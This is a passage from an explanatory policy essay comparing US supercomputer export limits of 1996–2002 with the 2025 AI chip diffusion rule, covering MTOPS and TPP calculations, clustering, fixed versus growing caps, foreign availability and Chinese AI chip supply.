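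Reinsch does not side with Lewis either. He thinks that people who want to sell American technology everywhere ignore how much of it will end up in China and Russia. He recalls that technology also leaked in the 1990s, but that it made little difference because the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it, and now it has one. This is a reason to think weak controls do more harm today than they did when he ran the system. He would rather put the effort into staying ahead.

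*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the current controls on China with CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its partners kept military technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

The other participants don't use the 1996 computer tiers in their arguments. Brookings bases its case on markets, as do Nvidia and Microsoft in their quoted objections. BIS traced the diffusion rule to its chip controls of October 2022, and Heim started his history with the first Trump administration. Harithas appeals to history in general terms when he says that a large enough restricted market eventually produces alternatives, but his example is China's drive for self-sufficiency after the American sanctions on Huawei and ZTE in 2019. The Commerce Department objected to the diffusion rule's burden on companies and its effect on diplomacy.

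Supporters of the diffusion rule have not replied directly to Lewis's comparison, but their arguments about clusters and supply chains suggest a reply. They could argue that a 1990s computer was useful by itself and several countries could build one, while a single AI chip is of little use for training a frontier model and almost nobody can make one. Whether that reply succeeds, and whether the Commerce Department's alternative does any better, depends on four questions of fact.

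1. Does a limit on a country's total computing power stay meaningful for longer than a limit on the speed of each machine?
2. Can a buyer that the United States refuses get comparable computing power from another supplier?
3. Can American officials find out who is using exported chips, including customers who only rent them over a network?
4. Does ranking countries make their governments cooperate less with the United States, or look for other suppliers, to a degree that outweighs what the limits achieve?

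## Whether a limit on total computing power lasts longer than a limit on each machine

The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) expected the computer limits of January 1996 to work for 18 to 24 months. It kept them unchanged for 42 months, then raised them five times in 31 months. Ordinary computers had caught up with the limits, and buyers had learned to connect machines that each stayed below them. The country caps of the 2025 diffusion rule were harder to get around in these ways, because officials measured them in total processing performance (TPP), which is added up across chips. But the caps would also have become outdated, because the leading AI developers kept building larger clusters and the computing needed for any given AI task kept falling.

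### How a computer got its MTOPS figure

The 1990s limits applied to a machine's composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The calculation, as revised in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), started from "computing elements", roughly the arithmetic circuits inside a processor. A processor that could add and multiply in the same clock cycle counted as two elements.

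The exporter first worked out each element's rate, R, in millions of operations per second. For floating-point arithmetic, the kind that most scientific work uses, R was the speed of addition or of multiplication, whichever was faster:

R = max(1/t_add, 1/t_mult)

Here t is the time one operation takes, in microseconds. An element that handled only whole numbers was rated at a third of its addition speed.

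The next step adjusted R for word length (WL), the number of bits in each number, to give the element's theoretical performance (TP):

TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

So 64-bit operations counted in full and 32-bit operations at two thirds. For a machine with a single element, TP was also the CTP. For a machine with several, the exporter ranked them from fastest to slowest and added them up:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

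The coefficients C gave less than full credit for each extra element. If the elements shared the same memory, every coefficient was 0.75.

In 1996 ordinary processors were far below 2,000 MTOPS, the speed above which military buyers in Tier 3 needed a license. Intel's 200 MHz Pentium Pro could finish one 64-bit floating-point operation per clock cycle, so its floating-point unit had a theoretical performance of 200 MTOPS. Four of these chips sharing memory in a server came to 200 × (1 + 3 × 0.75), or 650 MTOPS.

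By early 1999 a two-processor PC exceeded the limit. Intel's 500 MHz Pentium III could do two additions and two multiplications on 32-bit numbers in each cycle, so it counted as two elements, each with an R of 1,000 and a TP of 667. One chip was therefore rated at 667 + 0.75 × 667, or 1,167 MTOPS. Two chips on one board had four elements and were rated at 2,167 MTOPS.

Apple's Power Mac G4, which went on sale at the end of August 1999, crossed the line with a single processor. Its chip had a vector unit, which performs the same operation on several numbers at once, as well as a conventional floating-point unit. At 450 MHz the sum works out like this:

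| Element | Operations per cycle | R | Word length credit | TP | Coefficient | Contribution (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector unit, additions | 4 (32-bit) | 1,800 | 2/3 | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Vector unit, multiplications | 4 (32-bit) | 1,800 | 2/3 | 1,200 | 0.75 | 900 |
| Conventional unit, additions | 1 (64-bit) | 450 | 1 | 450 | 0.75 | 337.5 |
| Conventional unit, multiplications | 1 (64-bit) | 450 | 1 | 450 | 0.75 | 337.5 |
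| Total | | | | | | 2,775 |

The total matches TechJunkie's rating for the machine. By the same arithmetic, any G4 faster than about 325 MHz exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, including Apple's slowest model, which ran at 350 MHz.

Three quarters of the G4's figure came from the vector unit, whose 32-bit numbers suit graphics and sound better than weapons physics. Counting only 64-bit arithmetic, the machine would have scored 788 MTOPS. The government eventually accepted that the formula was flawed. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the replacement for CTP counted only 64-bit floating-point operations, which removed the "inflation" caused by short numbers.

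At the G4's launch, Steve Jobs said Apple was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide" (Freethink, *When the Mac was a "munition"*). He was exaggerating, because four weeks earlier BXA had raised the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 to 12,300 MTOPS. A designer in Bangalore could buy a G4 without a license, although the seller had to notify BXA first. Only the Tier 4 countries were largely closed to Apple, and military buyers in Tier 3 needed a license. Still, a desktop computer for graphic designers was now faster than the machines whose export BXA had wanted to control in 1996.

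### Five increases in 31 months

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) made the first increase, which the White House announced on July 1, 1999. Chief of staff John Podesta already expected a review of the Tier 2 limit in six months and a probable rise from 20,000 to between 32,000 and 36,000 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association. The Bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) raised the limit to 33,000 MTOPS in March 2000. The last increase, announced in January 2002, let exporters ship computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to Tier 3, according to the Bureau (2002).

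The table shows the fastest computer, in MTOPS, that a buyer could get without a license. Tier 3 buyers who worked on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons still needed a license.

| In force from | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 22, 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 3, 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 2,000; then 6,500 from January 23, 2000 |
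| March 10, 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 6,500; later 12,500 |
| October 13, 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 19, 2001 | No limit (merged into Tier 1) | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 3, 2002 | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit for Tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. From August 1999 onward, it doubled every eight months.

The limits also rose past the speeds that had first worried officials. In 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration set the Tier 2 limit at 10,000 MTOPS because computers at that speed and above had strategic uses. In August 1999 it let civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries, including China and Russia, have computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS. In the list of military applications that McLoughlin and Fergusson reproduce, nuclear blast simulation starts at 10,457 MTOPS, and nothing needs more than 22,000. After October 2000, the limit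 was higher than every entry on the list. Simulating a nuclear blast still took as much computing as before, but officials no longer believed they could keep computers that fast from anyone.

According to the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls*, the principle behind the increases is that an effective limit is just above the computing power that risky buyers can already get from non-American sources. The limit therefore has to change with what those sources offer, regardless of what the machines can do.

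The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the basis for the 1996 limits in *Export Controls* (1998). BXA had relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already "uncontrollable" and that 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. The study assumed that a model became uncontrollable after two years on open sale, because by then the first buyers would be replacing it and the maker would lose track of the old machines. GAO found no data to support this assumption. The study's estimates of how many units would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand, and it never calculated what tracking would cost. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when the study considered everything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

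GAO was right about the evidence, but the study's forecast for 7,000 MTOPS looks only a little early. In August 1999 BXA described computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS as uncontrollable because they were so widely sold, and by the Pentium III arithmetic, an ordinary two-processor PC exceeded 2,000 MTOPS that spring. The officials' mistake was waiting until the summer of 1999 to act, although they knew in 1996 that the numbers would be out of date by early 1998.

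By the end, the limits affected very few sales. GAO counted 395 computer export licenses in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. In fiscal 2001, according to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls*, BXA approved 32 applications worth $96.9 million and denied one. It returned 39 more without a decision, most often because the exporter didn't need a license.

### Why military buyers got the same limit as civilians

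Military buyers in Tier 3 had always needed a license at lower computer speeds than civilian buyers did. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) dropped the distinction in October 2000, except for weapons programs. Its second *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) attributes the old gap to a judgment that four-processor servers were easier to find, upgrade or assemble than eight-processor ones. Refusing a foreign army a four-processor machine was therefore pointless, but refusing it an eight-processor one might still have some effect.

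The 1999 limits fit this explanation. For chips with two elements each, such as the Pentium III, the CTP formula gives an eight-processor server 1.96 times the rating of a four-processor one. The civilian limit of 12,300 MTOPS was 1.89 times the military limit of 6,500. Four Pentium IIIs reach 6,500 MTOPS at about 780 MHz, and Intel was selling chips of that speed by the end of 1999.

By the autumn of 2000, officials had concluded that anyone who could assemble a four-processor machine could by then assemble an eight-processor one, because better processors, circuit boards, chipsets and operating systems were on sale all over the world. This improvement in server parts ended the distinction between civilian and military buyers, which in 1996 had been the main safeguard on fast computers going to Tier 3.

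### The 180-day wait

Congress made it harder for BXA to keep up. The defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, enacted in November 1997, required exporters to notify BXA before shipping a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The President could raise that level only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days.

BXA could raise the license limit for civilian buyers immediately, and did so on August 3, 1999. But because President Clinton had sent his report on July 26, the notice level had to stay at 2,000 MTOPS until January 23, 2000, when it rose to 6,500. BXA tied the change in the military limit to the same date. For almost six months, BXA had to take notices on sales of machines that it had publicly called uncontrollable.

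The next increase in the notice level, from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS, was in force for 22 days. The President reported it to Congress on August 30, 2000, and the six-month wait ran until February 26, 2001. By then the license limit was already 85,000. Congress had meanwhile shortened the wait to 60 days, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised the notice level to 85,000, effective March 20.

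In theory, the wait gave Congress time to judge how each increase would affect national security. McLoughlin and Fergusson record the complaint that the last several reports to Congress contained too little about those effects. If so, the wait delayed each increase without adding much scrutiny. The diffusion rule had no comparable waiting period, so BIS could have changed its caps as quickly as it could write a new rule.

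### Linking machines below the limit

Between October 2000 and January 2001 the Tier 3 limit tripled, from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS, much faster than processor speeds rose. The Bureau of Export Administration justified the increase by citing the wide availability of computers, including the computing power that people could get by "clustering numerous lower level personal computers together".

GAO describes two ways to build a fast computer out of slower products. The first, which GAO calls scalability, is to add processor boards or better microprocessors to a machine after delivery. Some models let the owner do this without the maker's help or knowledge, so an exporter could ship a machine with few enough processors to stay below the limit, and the buyer could add more later. The second is clustering, in which many networked PCs or workstations each work on part of a problem.

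Officials could have dealt with scalability by rating each model at the largest size it could reach, as the Stanford study proposed in 1998. GAO asked government agencies whether any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American machine, and the agencies produced no evidence of it.

Clustering was harder, because the CTP formula did not count it. The formula covered machines whose processors had separate memories, as long as specially designed hardware connected them. The coefficient for these machines was 0.75 for the 2nd to the 32nd element, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. Slow links reduced it further. But exporters were not to add together the performance of computers joined by an office network, a long-distance network or any connection that worked through software.

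Take 64 processors of 200 MTOPS each, about the level of the Pentium Pro. In one purpose-built machine with fast links they come to

200 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60) = 8,690 MTOPS

In 1996, any buyer in Tier 3 needed a license for a single computer with 64 processors of 200 MTOPS each. Nobody needed a license for the same processors in 64 PCs on an office network, because each PC was rated separately at 200 MTOPS.

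Messages between PCs on a network take much longer than messages inside a purpose-built machine, so a cluster of PCs did well on problems that split into nearly independent parts and badly on those where every processor constantly needs results from the others. For the first kind, though, the license requirement did little to hinder a patient buyer.

A better formula would not have helped much. BXA could have rated clusters, but it would still have had to control their parts, which were PCs. The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* predicted no particular enforcement problem while the limits covered only the most advanced models, which a few companies made in small numbers. It predicted trouble once the limits reached mass-market products. Clustering made mass-market products a substitute for the advanced ones, so BXA could only keep raising the limit.

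### What changes when officials count the total

The diffusion rule's allocation of 790 million TPP applied to a country's whole stock of licensed chips. A thousand linked chips used up exactly as much of it as a thousand chips in separate buildings, so linking them gained the buyer nothing. Faster chips just used up the allocation sooner:

| Nvidia chip | Speed that sets its TPP | TPP per chip | Chips that fill 790 million TPP |
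|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second | about 15,800 | 50,000 |
| B200 | 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second | 36,000 | about 22,000 |
| GB300 | 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second | 60,000 | about 13,000 |

For Rubin, the generation after these, Nvidia advertises 35,000 to 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That would lower the number to roughly 4,000 to 5,600 chips. The yearly small-order exception of 26.9 million TPP likewise covers fewer of the newer chips, about 450 GB300s compared with 1,700 H100s.

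Because the 2025 rule capped total computing power, BIS would not have had to rewrite it as chips improved. If BIS had instead capped the number of chips at 50,000, a country could have nearly quadrupled its computing power by buying GB300s in place of H100s, and officials would have had to keep revising the limit as new products came out, as BXA did after 1999.

TPP shares a weakness with CTP in how it treats short numbers. It counts the highest result over all bit lengths, so the GB300's TPP comes from its 4-bit speed. On 8-bit numbers the same chip scores 40,000, a third less. For a developer who trains models with 8-bit arithmetic, a third of the allocation that its GB300s used up would therefore go to speed it had no use for. Apple's customers were in a similar position when 32-bit graphics arithmetic made their computer count as a "supercomputer". TPP also leaves out memory. Nvidia's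 H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but much more memory, which often limits the speed of a finished model in use.

Clustering did not disappear entirely either, because some chips were not counted. Chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 counted only if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, was at least 5.92. This test made chips just under the 4,800 limit unattractive to design. To stay uncounted, a chip with a TPP of 4,799 needed an area of at least 811 square millimeters, which is about the size of an H100, but it had less than a third of the H100's performance. A small, efficient chip had to stay below 1,600, and matching one H100 took ten such chips.

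Gaming graphics cards were a larger gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security already had a license exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers. It extended that exception to every country outside the bottom group, and it counted only licensed chips toward the limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, so three of them have about the same total TPP as one H100. Each card has much less memory than an H100 and no fast direct link to the others, so they are a poor choice for training a very large model, but they are good enough for running modest ones.

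Buyers could also have combined small orders. Thirty companies in one country, each buying the yearly maximum, would together have imported about as much computing power as the whole country allocation, and none of it would have counted against that allocation. To train one model on those chips, they would have had to connect thirty data centers with different owners. This is the same clustering problem as in the 1990s, except that the parts would have been racks of equipment worth tens of millions of dollars, and BIS would have received a certificate for each buyer.

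### A fixed cap against a moving frontier

BIS set one flat figure for each country through 2027, but it gave national validated end users, the vetted data center operators, an allocation that grew by the quarter. The figures are for one company in one country:

| Quarter | Allocation (million TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949.5 | 60,000 |
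| 2025, third | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2,690 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3,482 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,273 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all four | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS meant each figure in the table to be about 12 months behind the cluster that the most advanced models would need. Shifting the figures a year earlier therefore shows that BIS expected those models to need 100,000 H100-equivalents in late 2024, 270,000 in late 2025 and 320,000 during 2026.

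The starting point was accurate. In the autumn of 2024, Elon Musk's xAI switched on Colossus, a cluster in Memphis with 100,000 H100s. But the figures for 2026 look much too low. The OpenAI data center at Abilene, Texas, which its builders planned to finish in mid-2026, has eight buildings, each designed for up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At 40,000 TPP per chip, the full site comes to 16 billion TPP, or about a million H100-equivalents. That is three times what BIS expected the frontier to need that year, and nearly four times what a validated operator could have had in one country at the end of the year. The site may hold fewer chips than it was designed for, and a developer may not use all of it to train one model, but these possibilities hardly account for such a large difference.

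The top category in the draft rule that the US Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 started at about 760,000 H100-equivalents in one country, more than twice the highest figure in the 2025 schedule.

By 1999 the MTOPS limits were too low to stop anything, since buyers could get the same computing power from ordinary products. The TPP caps would instead have become more restrictive with age. In 2026 they would still have stopped a buyer, and they would have held vetted operators further behind the frontier than the year BIS intended. The ordinary country allocation would have fallen furthest behind. Its 50,000 H100-equivalents were half of the Colossus cluster in late 2024 and would be 5 percent of Abilene at full capacity. That is a success for anyone who wants to keep frontier training in trusted places. But BIS would also have faced growing pressure to raise the caps, from governments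 and companies that had accepted American security conditions in exchange for being only one generation behind.

A cap on TPP also limits only how fast a country can compute, so a buyer can make up for less computing power by running its chips longer. By the formula in the rule's technical notes, training a model with N parameters on D pieces of data takes about 6 × N × D operations. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion pieces of text would take roughly 10²⁶ operations, the level at which BIS began to control model weights. If a middle-group country put its whole allocation of 50,000 H100s into one cluster and kept the chips at 40 percent of their peak speed, which is normal for large training runs, the cluster would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach 10²⁶ in 58 days. BIS described the allocation as enough for models "short of the frontier", but in January 2025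 a country that concentrated its chips could have come very close to the frontier.

### Falling cost per capability

The amount of computing that a given result requires is also falling quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In a more extreme case, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

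These figures are the dollar costs of using a model, so they can't be applied directly to a cap on chips. Part of the decline presumably comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't increase what can be done with an allocation measured in performance. Training costs may also fall at a different rate from the costs of use. But the cap would weaken seriously even under a much more cautious assumption. If the computing needed for a given result fell only threefold a year, 50,000 H100-equivalents would do after two years what 450,000 did at the start.

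Whether that defeats the cap depends on the cap's purpose. If the purpose is to prevent a particular ability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the cap works only for a time. Once one model has the ability, reproducing it takes less and less computing power, until it can be done under any fixed cap. Nuclear blast simulation became similarly hard to restrict in the 1990s, because the speed it required stayed at 10,457 MTOPS while computers on the market became faster than that. BIS could have used the cap to delay the danger, perhaps long enough for safeguards to be developed, but the protection would have expired.

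If the aim is to keep the United States and its partners ahead, a limit on total computing power lasts much longer than a limit on each machine. As Egan argued about DeepSeek, developers with more chips can apply the same efficiency gains on larger clusters. A country with a twentieth of the leader's computing power still has a twentieth after both become ten times as efficient. The limit stops protecting the lead only if extra computing power no longer produces better models, or if the leaders can't keep adding it.

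### The one limit that adjusted itself

The diffusion rule contained a limit that moved without officials having to choose a new number. The rule required a license to export the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS did not control open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, a limit that would rise as open models improved, because there is no reason to steal a model when a better one is free.

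A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable open model. Officials would identify that open model by its results on widely used benchmarks, then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. If the estimate were 3 × 10²⁶, the effective limit would rise from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶, and it would rise again when someone released a better open model.

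The rule specified that the threshold should not decrease with algorithmic improvements, so it would stay at 3 × 10²⁶ operations even if researchers later found a way to train the same model with half as many. BIS wanted exporters to be certain that an exempt model would remain exempt. Developers could classify their own models, using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling.

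A related exemption covered closed models that a company had made by training an open model further. It applied if the extra training took no more than a fixed number of operations or 25 percent of the figure for the best open model, whichever was higher. Because of a drafting error, the fixed number is 2 × 10²⁵ in the rule's introduction and 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the regulation itself.

When BIS published the rule, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the exemption had no effect yet. Like the computer limits of 1999 to 2002, the exemption follows the principle that the government should stop controlling what buyers can get elsewhere. BXA had applied that principle manually, through reviews every six months and reports to Congress, and had still fallen behind. A self-adjusting limit avoids the delay but takes the decision away from officials. Any developer in the world,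 including one in China, could have raised the American limit by publishing a good enough model.

BIS gave the chip allocations no such mechanism. It could have tied them to the size of the largest known clusters, which would have kept validated operators a year behind, as BIS intended. It could also have tied them to the best chips a country could buy from a supplier outside American control.

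## Whether refused buyers could get computing power from other suppliers

Refused buyers had few other suppliers in either period. In the 1990s hardly any foreign company sold fast computers to the countries that worried American officials, though those countries could get second-hand American machines or build modest ones from imported processors. AI chips are harder to replace. Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, nearly all of it for Chinese customers.

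### What counts as foreign availability

Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a product had foreign availability if controlled countries could get it from outside the United States without restriction, in enough quantity and of comparable enough quality to make the American control ineffective. A Japanese supercomputer didn't count if Japan also refused to sell to the same buyers, and neither did a much slower machine or a supply of only a few comparable machines.

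Once a product meets the whole definition, refusing a license achieves very little, because the foreign army gets its computer anyway and an American company loses the sale. The Commerce Department's principle of setting limits above foreign availability follows from this reasoning. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO, the congressional auditor, that the principle was Commerce's view and not the whole government's. The agency thought that foreign availability was hard to determine and that the United States helped create it by exporting computers and parts.

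A weaker form of the test remains in the rules on advanced chips and supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews some license applications case by case if a foreign-made item performs the same function and needs no license under the same rules.

### The Stanford study

The Stanford study behind the 1996 limits is *Building on the Basics* (1995). The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned it, and Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had about three months to complete it. The study starts from three premises: some important military problems need fast computers, some hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and governments can control the computers. If any premise is false, the control is unjustified or ineffective.

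From this they derived a range for a sensible limit. The bottom was the speed of the best machine that hostile countries could already get, either by building it themselves or by buying a model too widespread to control. The top was the speed at which the next important group of military applications began, because a higher limit would release computers that could run them.

The bottom was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and was expected to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military research applications started at roughly 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting and defense against anti-ship missiles, started at 10,000. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) chose the same figures as its limits, 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Tier 3 and 10,000 for all buyers in Tier 2.

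The study concluded that controls below about 7,000 MTOPS would soon fail, a judgment based mostly on American products. Makers of the largest supercomputers sold them directly and helped install them, but workstation makers relied on dealers and resellers. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, handled only large corporate accounts itself. Nobody could follow every machine from the factory to its user, so a refused buyer might get an American computer even if no foreign company made a comparable one.

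Besides the missing data on controllability, GAO objected that the study described only American military uses of fast computers, when the government had also asked what countries of concern could do with them. The study's principal author told GAO that the government didn't collect enough data on the subject. The study recommended collecting more, but the administration relaxed the controls without waiting for it. The Defense Department did no threat assessment because nobody had assigned it one.

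The Energy Department finished a study of computers and nuclear weapons in June 1998, more than two years after the limits changed. It found that fast computers would help China's program most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. A new nuclear state could design its first, simple weapons on personal computers. The value of a 7,000 MTOPS machine therefore depended heavily on who had it. The administration had not studied this difference when it set one civilian limit for all of Tier 3.

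### Who else sold fast computers in 1998

GAO also checked the market, and its findings don't fit the usual story that foreign competitors were waiting to take American sales:

| Maker | Capability in 1998 | Known sales to Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Three Japanese companies | Competed worldwide, two of them mainly at 20,000 MTOPS and above | Two reported none; Fujitsu gave only regional figures |
| One German company | Sold mainly in Europe | Several machines above 2,000 MTOPS |
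| One British company | Could build machines above 2,000 MTOPS | None; it had never sold one outside the European Union |
| China's Galaxy and Dawning programs | About 2,500 MTOPS; China announced a 13,000 MTOPS Galaxy, which US officials could not confirm | |
| India's Param program | About 2,000 MTOPS, by American estimates | |
| Russian institutes | Never above 2,000 MTOPS, according to one US official | |

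American companies and their subsidiaries dominated sales abroad and competed mainly with one another. None told GAO that it had lost a sale in a Tier 3 country to a foreign maker. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had controls much like the American ones, so their machines were not available "without restriction" either. GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources.

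When Japanese companies became serious rivals in the early 1980s, the United States sought Japan's cooperation and negotiated a joint control arrangement, which began in 1984. From 1991 each government had 30 days to review the other's license applications. The arrangement also restricted the United States. In 1993 the Clinton administration wanted to raise the shared definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS, but it could negotiate an increase only to 1,500.

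The absence of lost sales is weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States refused very few buyers. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sold 77 computers above 2,000 MTOPS to China and 19 to India without individual licenses. In fiscal 1997, the Commerce Department denied six license applications for fast computers. A Chinese university that could buy from Silicon Graphics had no reason to look for a German supplier, so GAO's survey provides little evidence of what buyers would have done under a strict control.

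William Reinsch, then the Commerce official in charge of export controls, responded to GAO's reports the day they came out. In the hearing record, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 1999), he called foreign availability an outdated test for computers. His staff had searched the internet and found dealers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering second-hand machines, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS. He cited a press report that officials of a close European ally had told their exporters to ignore American re-export rules. Foreign officials had also told GAO that they did not enforce those rules on unlicensed American computers.

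Reinsch also objected to the "sufficient quantity" requirement. He said China needed "four or five, or maybe ten" computers for much of its weapons work, and could get that many without an industry able to compete with IBM. He doubted that the United States could stop well-funded weapons laboratories from secretly obtaining machines much below 10,000 MTOPS.

GAO was right that no rival industry existed, but as Reinsch pointed out, a weapons laboratory didn't need one. The legal definition fits AI better than it fit weapons design. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips like the H100, so the quantity another supplier can deliver matters as much as the quality.

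### What India, China and Russia built for themselves

India is the period's clearest case of a restriction leading a country to build its own machines. India's weather bureau installed a Cray supercomputer in 1986 under security conditions that kept other Indian scientists from using it, according to Goodman and colleagues. Indian researchers disliked those conditions and the high price of foreign supercomputers, so they started building their own. The 64-processor Param 8600 of 1992 was the first supercomputer that a developing country produced. By 1995 there were more than 30 Param systems, including some in Canada, France, Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom.

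India still had to import processors because it had no factories that could make suitable ones. The Param used Intel's i860 and the transputer, a British chip designed for linking many processors together. According to the American estimate of 1998, the Param reached about 2,000 MTOPS. At that time, an Indian civilian could buy an American machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license. The program reduced India's dependence on foreign supercomputers, but it did not replace the machines that the United States still controlled.

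In 1978, China began work on a counterpart to the Cray-1, a 1976 American supercomputer. China's Galaxy-I passed state tests in 1983. The Galaxy-II followed in 1992, with a peak of 400 million floating-point operations per second, two and a half times the Cray-1's. Goodman and colleagues found that export restrictions had left fast computers without a clear place in Chinese planning. The government favored products that China could export and imported the technology it could not make well, but fast computers fit neither category. Work on them was scattered in small projects among at least a dozen institutes.

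The Elbrus-2, the most powerful computer the Soviet Union mass-produced, was slower than the Cray-1. After the Soviet collapse, one Russian institute built four units of a faster design, then stopped because it had no paying customers. Traditional users had little money, and buyers preferred imported workstations. This suggests that Western controls had sheltered Soviet computer makers from competition, although the economic crisis would have hurt them anyway.

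All three countries increasingly built their machines from Western processors, which supports the arms control agency's point that American exports helped create foreign availability. Reinsch similarly told the senators that the discussion "should not be about the box; it should be about the chips", and held up an IBM chip smaller than his fingernail that would exceed 2,000 MTOPS by itself. But he also said that factories around the world made chips in the millions. The 2025 rule did control chips, and AI chips are much scarcer than the ones Reinsch described.

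### Why AI chips have so few suppliers

American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips, but other companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic dies. A packaging plant then mounts the dies and memory stacks side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections. To make the most advanced dies, TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

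A rival supplier must replace several companies at once. China has a foundry, SMIC, and a memory maker, CXMT, but export controls keep the best lithography machines out of the country. According to Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's plans, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

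The foreign direct product rule gives the United States legal power over the parts of this chain outside its borders. It covers a foreign-made chip if the maker used certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory is a product of such technology. The rule applies only to particular kinds of chips, destinations and buyers. Nearly every advanced foundry uses American tools and design software, so TSMC needs American permission to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States. After Washington extended the rule to Huawei's own designs in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

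In the 1990s the United States had to rely on Japan and Germany to refuse the same buyers under their own laws. Now it can also threaten foreign companies directly, because a foundry could hardly operate without American equipment and software. The United States can also discourage buying from Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American law, because Huawei had probably used American technology to design or make them.

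### How much the Chinese makers can supply

China's AI chip industry is growing quickly in units. The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, as reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026):

| Maker | Share of units shipped in China, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34 percent (678,000 chips, down 44 percent in a year) |
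| Huawei | 28 percent (572,000, up from just over 300,000) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7 percent |
| Cambricon | 5 percent |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4 percent |
| Hygon | 3 percent |

Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, gives a more favorable picture, saying Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China. IDC doesn't say whether its Nvidia figure includes smuggled chips. Cambricon's 5 percent comes to about 100,000 chips, a fifth of its target for all of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026 as China accelerates domestic hardware*.

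IDC's growth rates imply that China received about 1.9 million AI chips in the first half of 2025, so the total hardly changed. Chinese chips replaced Nvidia's roughly one for one, but a typical Chinese chip is slower.

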